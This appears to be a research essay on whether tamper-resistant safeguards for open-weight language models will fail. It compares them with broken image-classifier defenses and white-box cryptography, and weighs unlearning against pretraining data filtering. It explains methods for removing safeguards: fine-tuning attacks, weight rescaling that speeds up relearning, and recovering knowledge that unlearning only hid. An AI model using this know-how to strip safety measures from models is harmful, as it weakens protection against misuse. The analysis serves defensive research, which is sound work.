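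How much weight a forecaster should give the old record therefore depends on how the safeguard resists tampering. If the only evidence is that the attacker's loss stalled or the training run crashed, the history of gradient masking applies directly, and the safeguard is probably more likely to fail than the average published defense. That history matters much less if the designers can show that training ran smoothly, at several learning rates and with several optimizers, and that the model still did not become both harmful and capable.

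## Can a limit be drawn around what a weight holder may do?

A weight holder can always try a learning rate or optimizer that the developer didn't test. Researchers who defended image classifiers could define the full set of attacks with the perturbation budget ε, which specifies exactly which inputs count. A limit on how far the weights may move cannot define the set of tampering attacks in the same way. Limits on compute, tools or capability loss define it better, though only some of them restrict a real attacker.

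### What ε made possible

For the small CIFAR-10 photographs, the usual limit is 8/255, which means no color value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Rando and colleagues explain that image researchers needed a limit because the right label depends on the image. If an attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, the classifier's output of "dog" would be correct. With a small limit, the original label stays correct, so any other output is an error.

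Agreeing on a number also made scores comparable. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that runs the same automated attacks, AutoAttack, on every defense and supplements them with adaptive attacks from other researchers. It drew on more than 120 evaluations. Some defenses, such as classifiers whose gradients are zero, are ineligible because they make standard attacks fail. A model's score is its robust accuracy, the share of images it still labels correctly under attack.

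Scores at 8/255 have risen slowly and held up. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists a 2021 model at 66.1% and a 2023 model at 71.1%. It tracks only three models, so the official leaderboard may have higher scores. An older copy of the leaderboard on Carlini's website lists a 2019 defense at 59.53%, in a table that includes papers from 2022. The maintainers of RobustBench accept stronger attacks from anyone, so other researchers had about three years to lower that score. The progress is partial, since even the 2023 model gets nearly three in ten images wrong.

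The best-scoring models use adversarial training, which depends on ε as well, because ε determines which perturbed images the developer trains on.

A fixed limit also makes certificates possible. A certificate is a proof that no attack within the limit can succeed. Rando and colleagues cite randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the most common label as the answer. If an attacker shifts the original image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The old and new clouds still overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. A simple version of the guarantee is

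R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. No perturbation shorter than R can change the answer. With σ at 0.5 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) and p at 90%, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. A change of that total length, spread evenly across all 3,072 color values, shifts each one by about three brightness levels. The developer must estimate p from a sample, so there is a small chance of error, but the guarantee doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is.

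### A limit that real attackers ignore

Critics objected early on that attackers outside a laboratory don't have to stay within ε. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that people could not see, and found no compelling case. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture heavily to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers won't mind. Ian Goodfellow, whose work four years earlier had done much to popularize small perturbations, co-wrote the paper.

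They also pointed out that ε is a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture one pixel to the side is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change by the usual distance measures.

Rando and colleagues accept that ε was a simplification but defend it because they consider robustness within ε necessary, though not sufficient, for real robustness. A classifier that fails on tiny changes will also fail against an attacker with more freedom, so progress on the simplified problem was at least progress on part of the real one. A limit on tampering can likewise be useful to researchers even if real attackers ignore it. The limit has to be precise, and a safeguard that fails against attackers who stay within it should also fail against less restricted ones.

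The two fields need a limit for different reasons. Tamper-resistance researchers need one because otherwise the attacker always wins. They don't need ε to define success, since a harmful answer is harmful however the attacker obtained it. Gilmer and colleagues ask that a threat model be non-trivial, meaning that no practical attack always succeeds. Tampering without limits fails this test if, as Casper and colleagues hold, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. Image researchers avoided the problem by never letting the attacker change the weights. If they had, Rando and colleagues note, the attacker could have trained the classifier to be inaccurate.

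### Why a distance between weights means little

The most direct counterpart to ε would be a limit on how far an attacker may move the weights from the released version. Some developers already use such a distance when they simulate attacks during training. For example, the defense in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) takes one step of length ε through weight space in the direction that most reduces the loss on harmful examples. It then adjusts the model so that steps like this reduce that loss only a little.

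A model with only two weights is enough to show why distance fails as a rule for attackers. Let

f(x) = a · b · x

The model multiplies every input by 6 whether a = 2 and b = 3 or a = 200 and b = 0.03. These two sets of weights are about 198 units apart, but nobody could distinguish the models by using them.

A small change can also have a large effect. Adding 0.01 to b changes the first model from 6x to 6.02x, an increase of 0.3%, but changes the second from 6x to 8x, an increase of a third. Subtracting 0.03 from b in the second model makes it output zero for every input. A rule that the weights may move by at most 1 would therefore forbid the harmless rewrite from one version to the other, while allowing an attacker to destroy the second model.

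Rescaling also changes how a model responds to training, and SpecDef exploits this. In a simulated attack, a step of length 0.01 would change the first model's output by about 0.6% and the second's by a third. A developer who prepared for steps of that length would therefore be preparing for a much weaker attack on the first model than on the second.

Large networks have the same freedom. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) cites *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu, Bengio and Bengio, 2017) for the case of networks with a common kind of layer that leaves positive signals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling the input to such a layer doubles its output, so anyone with the weights can multiply one layer by a positive number and divide the next by the same number without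 changing any answer.

Transformers allow a version of this too. An attention head computes how strongly one token should draw on another by multiplying two lists of numbers, called a query and a key. Multiplying the query weights by α and dividing the key weights by α leaves the product unchanged. This takes a single pass over those weights and no training data. Rosati and colleagues trained a small language model to lose a skill, then rescaled its weights this way. The model relearned the skill in 280 steps before the change and in 25 steps with α at 32. This was a single comparison, but the two versions gave the same outputs, so the difference in speed must come from how the weights represented the model. A similar change also affected how fast models trained on filtered data relearned what the filter had removed.

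In real models, the weights that produce harmful behavior may also be very close to those that produce safe behavior. In their earlier paper on SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues considered protecting a model by moving it further from the weights an attacker wants. They rejected the idea because a pretrained model usually starts close to good weights for a new task, and methods designed to increase this distance have not worked.

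A better distance measure could treat all rescaled versions of a model as the same point. It would correctly put the two versions of f(x) at distance zero, but it would not separate a model that refuses from a compliant one nearby. Measuring the change in a model's outputs would not help much either. A tampered model might differ from the original only when someone asks for help with a weapon, and an average over ordinary requests would hardly show the difference.

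### Limits on time, tools and usefulness

Qi and colleagues suggest burglary ratings for safes as a model. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating covers no other attacks, but a buyer knows what it means and another tester can check it.

The rating is useful partly because of where safes are kept. A burglar has to carry tools to the building, and fifteen minutes may be long enough for a guard to arrive. A weight holder is more like a burglar who has taken the safe home, since no one will interrupt the attack and software tools don't have to be carried. A developer can still state a claim in the same form, but weight holders don't face the time pressure that burglars do.

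Tamirisa and colleagues set such a limit at 500 steps. Casper and colleagues observe that researchers measure attacks in tokens, steps, compute or effort and have not settled on one. A safeguard that does well on one measure may still be cheap to remove, since even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues also report that outside testers have so far found resistance to at most several hundred steps, although designers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Attackers don't have to stop at step 500, and money constrains them only at a scale far above what most researchers test.

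The RepNoise paper, like the TAR paper, limits its claim to fine-tuning, but fine-tuning has many settings. The main RepNoise tests used three learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.00008, but the paper's threat model did not explicitly restrict attackers to that range. When ε is set at 8/255, by contrast, a tester can tell whether an image is allowed without knowing how the attacker made it.

A longer list of permitted attacks would be fairer, but Casper and colleagues say that nobody yet knows in general which attack settings a test must include and which are redundant. Unlike the list of burglary tools, which is a reasonable guess about what burglars carry, a list of permitted fine-tuning methods is a poor guess about what a weight holder will use, because switching methods may only mean downloading a different program.

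An attacker can't ignore the capability requirement, because they want a model that is useful to them. Gilmer and colleagues describe a similar constraint on people who write malware, who can disguise a program in any way that gets it past a detector but still need it to run. Usefulness is therefore a more natural limit than ε, which researchers chose.

The limit has to concern the right ability. A test that excludes every tampered model with a lower general-knowledge score could miss some successful attacks, because an attacker can keep the original model for ordinary work. A threshold on the harmful task itself would avoid this, but competence at that task is harder to measure.

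The need for specialized data may be another real constraint, though Casper and colleagues consider this unclear. If it is one, a claim such as "resists anyone with fewer than 1,000 expert-written examples" would describe an actual obstacle, unlike a cap on training steps, which mostly reflects how the test was set up.

### What a certificate would have to specify

Randomized smoothing covers every perturbation up to a given length. For weights, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues define a certificate as a lower bound on the time that the fastest permitted attack needs:

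B(θ) ≤ min over A in 𝒜 of τ(θ, A)

Here θ is the released model, and τ(θ, A) is the number of training updates before attack A brings the loss on harmful data down to a chosen level. The bound B is the number of updates the developer guarantees the model will withstand. The developer must specify the attacker's data, the target loss, the kind of model, and the family 𝒜 of permitted attacks, including which weights the attacker trains, the optimizer, and the step sizes.

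The guarantee depends on 𝒜, and allowing the attacker a single direct edit to a weight can reduce it from infinitely many steps of gradient descent to one. In the earlier example, f(x) = a · b · x with inputs of 1 or −1, suppose an attacker wants the model to return its input unchanged. If the developer releases the model with both weights at zero, each weight's gradient is zero because the other weight is zero. Gradient descent never changes the weights, so the developer could truthfully certify that it will never succeed. But an attacker can first set b to 1, which leaves the output at zero for every input. One step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 1 then sets a to 1, and the model returns its input unchanged.

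This is an extreme case of a general result in the paper. If a developer bases a certificate on a property that rescaling doesn't change, and means it to hold for every rescaled version of the model, the guaranteed time can't exceed the time for the version that trains fastest. The certificate could still be useful if even that version trained slowly. If the claim is about compute and not just the number of updates, the developer would also have to count the compute used for any editing before training.

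Several groups are working toward guarantees of this kind. *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*, a July 2026 paper with the same lead author, comes closest to a certificate. As its title indicates, the method aims to control curvature for particular kinds of data, whereas SpecDef slows all fine-tuning. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues say the guarantees in this line of work hold under specified assumptions about the attack. Such guarantees therefore fall short of a proof that covers every weight holder.

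Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to plateaus in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. Plateaus are regions where the loss is so flat that the gradient gives an attacker little guidance. They argue that earlier methods based on curvature are impractical for large models because estimating curvature takes too much compute. In their experiments, the protected models withstood attackers who fine-tuned only on harmful data and tried various training setups. The model with two zero weights is also on a plateau, and a single edit moved it off. The protection their method gives will depend on how hard its plateaus are to leave, including for someone who edits the weights before fine-tuning.

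A certificate against fine-tuning would not cover attacks such as removing a refusal direction. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues regard resistance to fine-tuning as necessary for any broader guarantee, much as Rando and colleagues regard robustness to perturbations within ε as necessary for security in practice. A narrow certificate could therefore be as useful to research as the ε bound was, as long as nobody mistook it for protection against every kind of tampering.

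### What "broken" means without a boundary

In their essay *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando and colleagues base their case largely on the loss of clear boundaries. They list seven difficulties and find five of them in research on models that resist fine-tuning. Success is hard to define when it means "harmful" text, and the attacker has no natural limit. It is harder to find the strongest attack and to design a defense on firm principles, and both harm and usefulness are hard to measure. Testers also have to make sure that gradients are well behaved in a space that often has 1,000 times as many dimensions as the input, and they have more settings to get wrong.

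However, they count one more difficulty for jailbreak research, which is that companies change their hosted chatbots without notice, making results hard to reproduce. Everyone who downloads a set of weights can test the same model, so in this respect tamper-resistance researchers are as well placed as image researchers were.

With no boundary on what a weight holder may do, a forecaster has reason to be more pessimistic than the old failure rate suggests. The successes in that record, chiefly adversarial training, depended on ε. If they worked because ε kept the attacker in a small, known region, few of them could carry over to weights. The language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had no ε either, but the comparison is suggestive at best, because their designers had also tested them badly.

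But without a boundary, it is also unclear what should count as a failure. The attacks by Qi and colleagues refuted TAR's original claim but not its revised one, although only the stated limit had changed. No experiment is needed to show that a claim to resist all fine-tuning is false. Counting it as a broken defense raises the failure rate without showing how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguard.

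The pessimistic argument is stronger when it concerns methods. Nobody has shown that a technique can do for weights what adversarial training did for images, and the reasons it worked on images mostly don't apply. This should lower expectations even for a safeguard that claims to work only within stated limits, though less than for one that states none. The argument about definitions affects which claims a forecaster should count. Those that no experiment could confirm should be left out, and the rest should be judged within the limits on compute, tools and data that their designers specified.

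Researchers could agree on a limit by convention even if there is no natural one. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding choose formal, well-defined subproblems, as image researchers did with ε. They also present the opposing view, that the field has stopped solving toy problems because it is finally facing real ones. Casper and colleagues mention two toolkits, from teams led by Hossain and Dombrowski, that could supply common tests, but they think no framework yet covers the full range of tampering. Developers are further behind. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025, they found tests under tampering reported only for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

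## Does removing knowledge put a safeguard outside the comparison?

The attacks on image classifiers and chatbots described so far used abilities the model already had. The classifier that mistook a panda for a gibbon had learned to recognize gibbons, and a jailbroken chatbot gives answers it could have given before its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose instead that a developer keeps all text about biological weapons out of a model's training. If the weights don't contain the facts, an attacker can't extract them by prompting the model, steering its activations or removing a refusal direction. The attacker has to find the knowledge elsewhere and teach it to the model.

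The best argument for exempting some tamper-resistant safeguards from the record of broken image defenses is that an attacker would have to teach the model the knowledge that was removed. The researchers who broke the image defenses were searching for a weak point in a finished model. Teaching a model requires suitable training material, which a cleverer search won't supply. But the argument works only if the knowledge is really absent, and many methods meant to remove knowledge merely hide it.

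### Refusal, unlearning and filtering

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge intact. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining gives a model its capabilities and that later training mostly brings them out in usable form. An attacker therefore only has to change when the model uses its knowledge, which makes refusal training the safeguard on weights most like an input-space defense.

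Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining, but the usual result looks more like concealment. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology and scored 29.9% on WMDP-Bio. After fine-tuning on five examples, none from the unlearned material, it scored 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples on other subjects can't have taught it that much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been there.

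Other unlearning methods did little better in the retraining tests that Rosati and colleagues ran for their SpecDef paper. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduces a newer method and reports that neither this method nor the older ones tested were robust to fine-tuning.

A toy model from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues shows how training can hide a fact without erasing it. The model has one weight, which starts at zero and is also its output. The developer trains it on one secret label, either 1 or −1, and then on many harmless examples labeled 0. At a learning rate of 0.1, the secret label moves the weight to 0.1 or −0.1, and each harmless example shrinks it by a tenth. After 20 harmless examples, the weight is about 0.012 or −0.012. The output is close to zero either way, but the sign of the weight still reveals the secret. Unlearning that works like this resembles gradient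 masking, because the model passes the developer's test while the weakness remains.

The third approach, and the least like an input-space defense, is to filter the pretraining data so that the model never learns the material. Rathi and Radford tested it on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they removed individual medical words and phrases, the largest model did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equal to a thirtyfold cut in compute. Both effects grew with model size. Filtering was also ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

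### Did the attack find the knowledge or supply it?

A rise in test scores after an attack doesn't show that the knowledge was hidden, because the attack may have taught the model something. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with Phi-1.5, a small language model, and questions about fictitious authors. Phi-1.5 couldn't have known anything about these authors, because other researchers invented them after its release. When the team fine-tuned it on questions about some of them, it also got better at questions about the others. The questions evidently shared patterns that helped the model guess.

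Even a prompt can carry a lot of information. Feng and colleagues calculate that a 100-token attack prompt, with about 32,000 possible tokens at each position, can hold roughly 1,500 bits. Specifying the right answers to 55% of 1,300 four-choice questions takes about 1,430 bits, and one such prompt achieved close to 55% against an unlearned model. The prompt therefore had room for the answers, but it more likely reactivated knowledge the model still had, because the attackers had optimized it on fewer than ten questions.

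A model can also score far above chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology. According to *Deep Ignorance*, always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46%. A model could learn that shortcut during an attack and appear to have recovered a good deal of biological knowledge.

### What *Deep Ignorance* found

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two words from a list associated with hazardous biology. That was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version sent the flagged documents from the final phase to a classifier, which kept the ones it labeled harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

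The team removed WMDP-Bio questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version that doesn't present the choices side by side, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it. Scores on general tests did not fall noticeably.

The main attack trained the models twice on 24,453 documents about hazardous biology, for a total of 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted it substantially, lasting more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. They compared filtering mainly with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations on harmful text. They left out TAR because of its cost and side effects.

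In the most informative comparison, the team fine-tuned the models on harmless data, Wikipedia articles with no biology focus. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. We would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering keeps a model from learning it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets the same standard for unlearning: harmless fine-tuning should not bring back the forgotten material in a model retrained without it, but tends to in an unlearned model.

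The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses held up when the models were fine-tuned and then given the same open-book test. Here the attacker supplies the facts and relies on the model's general ability to read and reason, which filtering is supposed to preserve.

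How much this weakness matters depends on how much the model adds to what an attacker could do alone. An attacker who can find the right paper can read it without a model's help. But human experts search the literature better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think models that know a field may also search its literature better than models that don't. The researchers know of no direct test of this in large models.

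Filtering also seems to work better for some kinds of harm than others. Casper and colleagues report that it works well for whole fields of science but poorly for narrower scientific topics and for tendencies such as toxicity. One team that applied filtering to gpt-oss found it ineffective. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model learns precise facts from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove, but doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or willing to help with crime. The argument for exempting safeguards from the comparison therefore applies only to those that withhold knowledge.

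### Teaching can be cheap

Even if an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge, the safeguard may not hold. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one full fine-tuning attack from *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50 if the attacker already has the data.

Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiments on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and withheld viral proteins from the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting properties of viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely unchanged. Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. The cost rose with model size but stayed below $80 even for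 the largest model. These tests measure prediction, and Maiwald and colleagues caution that they don't measure the ability to cause harm.

Yet the protein results support the claim that attackers need data. When the team removed only some virus families, performance fell mainly on those families, so the models had learned little about one family from the others. An attacker would need sequences from the right family, but most of the relevant ones are already public. For other subjects, collecting the data could be the main difficulty.

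Filtered models have also failed when measured by compute. If a developer claims that a filtered model resists fine-tuning on the missing material, the evidence so far gives little reason to expect a low failure rate. The claim that an attacker has to obtain the material from somewhere else is better supported.

### The rescaling challenge

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues questioned whether missing knowledge explained the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance*. They rescaled the query and key weights of both the strongly filtered model and the unfiltered model by a factor α. This rescaling changes how a model responds to training but not its answers.

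They then fine-tuned each model on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions in 293 updates and tested it on 100 others. They repeated every run with three orderings of the training questions. The table gives average accuracy at the end and the median number of updates before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%.

| Model | α | Training questions | Held-out questions | Updates to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
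| Unfiltered | 1 (no rescaling) | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 1 (no rescaling) | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Without rescaling, the filtered model was harder to train. With α at 8, it matched the unfiltered model on the training questions. In the last row, rescaling made the unfiltered model slower to attack than the filtered one, although nobody had removed anything from its training data. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude at the start of their paper that the earlier resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", but they later limit this conclusion to these runs and this training budget.

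The narrower version is easier to defend. On the held-out questions, rescaling closed about three-fifths of the gap between the two models, leaving the filtered one six points behind. Held-out questions are the better measure of recovered knowledge, because a model can do well on training questions by memorizing the answers. But there were only 100 held-out questions, so six points is six questions, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points from chance alone. That is too imprecise to tell whether the remaining gap is real. Repeating the runs with a different training order doesn't remove this uncertainty, because they all used the same 100 questions.

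The choice of questions is another problem, because Rosati, Carbo and colleagues drew on all 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio, including those that O'Brien and colleagues had excluded as guessable. The two lowest held-out scores, 42.7% and 45.3%, are no better than what always choosing the longest answer would score. The unfiltered model had scored only about 50% when O'Brien and colleagues finished training it, and the attack raised its score to 60%. Some of that gain, and some of the filtered model's, may be skill at taking this particular test.

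Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also report no run of the unfiltered model with α at 8. That comparison would matter most to a weight holder, who would use the best rescaling available for whichever model they had. If rescaling also made the unfiltered model faster to train, filtering would still provide an advantage. The researchers used one optimizer, plain gradient descent, at one learning rate, and note that other optimizers need separate analysis. Their attack lasted 293 updates, about a thirtieth as long as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and trained on test questions instead of scientific documents.

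O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. For now, the experiment is good evidence that a slow attack doesn't prove the knowledge is missing, since rescaling can also make an unfiltered model slow to attack. It is much weaker evidence that filtering adds no resistance.

### Why zero information doesn't guarantee a slow attack

The same paper contains a mathematical result that doesn't depend on these experiments. If the mutual information between a model's weights and a set of excluded documents is zero, studying the weights gives no help in guessing what the documents say. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove that zero mutual information alone cannot guarantee that the model will be slow to learn the missing material.

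Their example is again the model f(x) = a · b · x, but with *b* fixed at 1. The developer releases the model with *a* untrained and equal to zero, so the output contains no information about the right answer, which is the input itself. One step of gradient descent sets *a* to 1, and the model then gets every answer right.

The model learned quickly because its input already contained everything it needed, and it only had to pass that on. A large language model trained on filtered data may be in a similar position for some tasks. Its training covered ordinary biology and chemistry, and a dangerous skill might require only a small adjustment to what it learned there. Zero mutual information with one set of documents doesn't rule this out, because the model may learn most of the same skill from the permitted documents.

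But the example involves a simple rule that a single training example can convey. If the missing knowledge consists of many separate facts that nobody could infer from permitted material, the attacker has to supply each one. They might do so in very few updates, since one update can draw on many documents. The theorem therefore limits what a developer can promise about the number of updates. The developer could still make a promise about data, namely that no amount of fine-tuning on unrelated material will produce facts that the weights carry no information about.

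### Where filtering belongs, and how to test it

Filtering deserves its own reference class when the developer claims that the weights don't supply the dangerous knowledge. The image defenses offer no precedent for that claim, because attackers never had to teach a classifier anything. Refusal training should still be judged against the record of those defenses, as should unlearning unless its designers can show that the knowledge is gone. The old failures are also relevant if the developer claims that fine-tuning a filtered model on the relevant data will be slow, since that depends on how the attacker's training behaves.

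Some new methods would be hard to classify. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter medical documents out of pretraining, then periodically train the model to predict some of them less well. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring a model with about a billion parameters up to the level of an unfiltered one. The attacker needed 0.10 million tokens against filtering alone and 2.09 million against the combination. Both amounts are tiny, but the second is about twenty times the first.

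Missing documents can't explain that difference, because both models lacked the same documents in ordinary training. The extra resistance comes from training against the material, so a different attack might get around some of it. Glarou and Jaggi chose the best learning rate and schedule for attacking each model, which is more than many designers do, but they acknowledge that they didn't try every kind of modification. They also found a version that seemed stronger than it was. When the two kinds of training shared the optimizer's running statistics, a small model looked far worse at medicine before the attack, but the attack reversed nearly all of the additional damage in its first few steps.

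Researchers could test whether a model lacks the withheld knowledge by dividing the facts into two groups, neither of which helps in inferring the other. They would fine-tune the model on one group and test it on both. If it improves on the group left out of fine-tuning, the attack has either uncovered hidden knowledge or taught the model to guess. To distinguish these explanations, they could run the same attack on a model of the same size that has certainly never seen the facts, or run it with invented facts of similar difficulty. A model that lacks the knowledge should learn the real facts no faster than the invented ones.

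The test would also have to let the attacker choose the best rescaling, learning rate and optimizer separately for the filtered and unfiltered models, and continue until progress stops. Feng and colleagues recommend that an attack inject as little information as possible. That is the right rule for detecting hidden knowledge, but to measure how much material it takes to teach a model, the attacker has to supply more and more relevant material. If the filtered model still needs much more than the unfiltered one under each model's best attack, filtering provides real resistance, and the extra material measures how much.

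## Is software protection a closer precedent?

Apart from filtering, most safeguards on model weights leave the dangerous knowledge in the file and try to keep the person who holds the file from using that knowledge. Software companies have a similar problem. A video player has to contain a key that unlocks films, but the company doesn't want customers to extract and publish it. Customers run the player on their own machines, so they can pause the program, read its memory and rewrite its code.

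Copy protection is supposed to stop people from using or sharing a product they haven't paid for. It often relies on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. White-box cryptography is a special case that hides a key inside code the attacker can run and inspect. Companies tend to keep their designs secret, so the best figures come from white-box cryptography, where researchers have published designs and held contests.

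### A key hidden in tables

In *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation* (2002), Chow, Eisen and colleagues tried to protect the key of AES, a standard cipher. An ordinary AES program has the key in memory while it runs, where anyone with a debugger can see it. In principle, a designer could replace the program with one table that lists every possible block of data with its encryption under that key. Someone who had the table would learn no more than someone who could run the program but not look inside it, but the table would need about 5.4 × 10³⁹ bytes.

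Chow and colleagues approximated it with a network of small tables, about 770 kilobytes in all. The workings of AES are public, so an attacker could easily compute the key from plain tables. They therefore scrambled each one. If Y is the step that follows X, the program contains only

X′ = G ∘ X ∘ F⁻¹ and Y′ = H ∘ Y ∘ G⁻¹

F, G and H are random one-to-one scramblings, and the rightmost operation in each formula runs first. When the program runs X′ and then Y′, G⁻¹ undoes G, and neighboring steps undo F and H. The attacker sees the tables for X′ and Y′ but not X, Y or the scramblings. SpecDef, the safeguard that raises a model's curvature, relies on a similar cancellation.

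In 2004, Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi presented the attack that broke this design, described in *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation* (2005). No single table obviously reveals the key. But when they combined the tables for a whole round of AES, the scramblings inside the round canceled out, leaving only those at its edges. They could work out the remaining scramblings, and then the key, by feeding in chosen inputs and comparing the outputs over three consecutive rounds. This takes fewer than 2³⁰ (about a billion) steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for trying every key. SpecDef has a similar weakness, because combining its paired matrices undoes the rescaling.

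Chow and colleagues conjectured that no perfect long-term defense exists and recommended replacing the software regularly, so that each version would need to resist attack only for a limited time. Other groups proposed new designs. *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (Goubin, Rivain and Wang, 2020) reports that attackers broke these too, some shortly after publication and others years later.

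### How long contest entries lasted

Since 2017, researchers have run public contests called WhibOx, in which designers submit programs with a hidden key and attackers try to extract it. Attackers eventually broke all 218 entries in the first three contests.

| Year | Algorithm | Entries | How long they lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | 13 lasted more than a day, and none more than 28 days |
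| 2019 | AES | 27 | Three were unbroken at the deadline but fell days or weeks later |
| 2021 | ECDSA, a method of signing messages | 97 | None lasted more than 35 hours |

The 2017 and 2019 counts come from Goubin and colleagues, who also broke the three 2019 survivors. The 28-day limit comes from the organizers of the WhibOx contest (2019). They closed submissions 20 days before the final deadline, so each of the three survivors had lasted at least 20 days. The 2021 figures come from *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022), which the most successful attackers and the winning designers wrote together.

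This record gives a cleaner base rate than the record of image defenses. Attackers could download every entry and earned points for breaking it, so we don't have to worry that many defenses were never attacked. It is also clear when an entry has been broken, because an attacker can check whether an extracted key is correct. But anyone could enter anonymously and without peer review, and many entries were probably weaker than a typical published defense. That would explain some of the quick failures, but the best entries were broken too.

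The attackers also knew less than someone attacking a published safeguard would, because designers didn't have to explain their methods. This often made little difference. Treff (2019), in *Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates*, lists several attacks on the 2017 entries that can run automatically, with little or no study of the code. One records the values a program computes over many runs and looks for correlations with a guessed part of the key. Goubin and colleagues say this method could break most of the entries, but the 2017 winner took a lot of manual work to understand.

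In 2021, Barbu and colleagues ran automated attacks on all 97 entries. ECDSA needs a new secret number for each signature, and if two different messages share a number, anyone can compute the key. A white-box program can't rely on outside randomness, since the attacker could switch it off, so it has to derive the number from the message. Many designers did this badly, and looking for repeated numbers broke 60% of the entries. Looking for subtler patterns in the numbers broke 72%, and recording what the programs passed to a standard arithmetic library broke 32%.

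The AES designs had improved between 2017 and 2019, but attackers still broke the ECDSA entries within two days. Designers of tamper-resistant safeguards are also working on a new target, and experience from an older one may help them less than they hoped.

Judging by the scoreboard, the top two designs in the 2024 WhibOx contest, which again used ECDSA, appear to have been broken by each other's teams. In this contest, an attacker who breaks a design receives the points it has at that moment. The winning design scored 224.03, the same score the runner-up's team earned as attackers, and the runner-up's design scored 160.15, the same score the winner's team earned as attackers.

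### What theory permits

The failure of existing designs can't establish whether a better one is possible. Ideally, an obfuscated program would be a "virtual black box", from which nobody could efficiently compute anything that they couldn't also learn by running it on inputs of their choice. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2012, first presented in 2001) that no method can do this for all programs.

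The proof starts from two programs. The first returns a secret value β when given a secret input α, and returns zero otherwise. The second takes a program as input and checks whether it turns α into β. Someone who has the first program's code, however scrambled, can give it to the second and get the answer "yes", while someone who can only send inputs to the two programs has no such code and would have to guess the secrets. The code therefore always reveals something that running the programs doesn't. Barak and colleagues turn this into a single family of programs whose original code anyone can reconstruct from any working version.

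"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" calls its own counterexample "somewhat contrived", and the counterexample doesn't imply that every useful program is impossible to protect. Under widely believed assumptions, the paper extends the result to circuits with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates, which are simple relatives of neural networks. But this proves only that some such circuits are impossible to obfuscate, and nobody has shown that a language model is one of them. A developer also doesn't need a virtual black box, because attackers could learn a good deal about a model's weights without being able to make it both harmful and capable.

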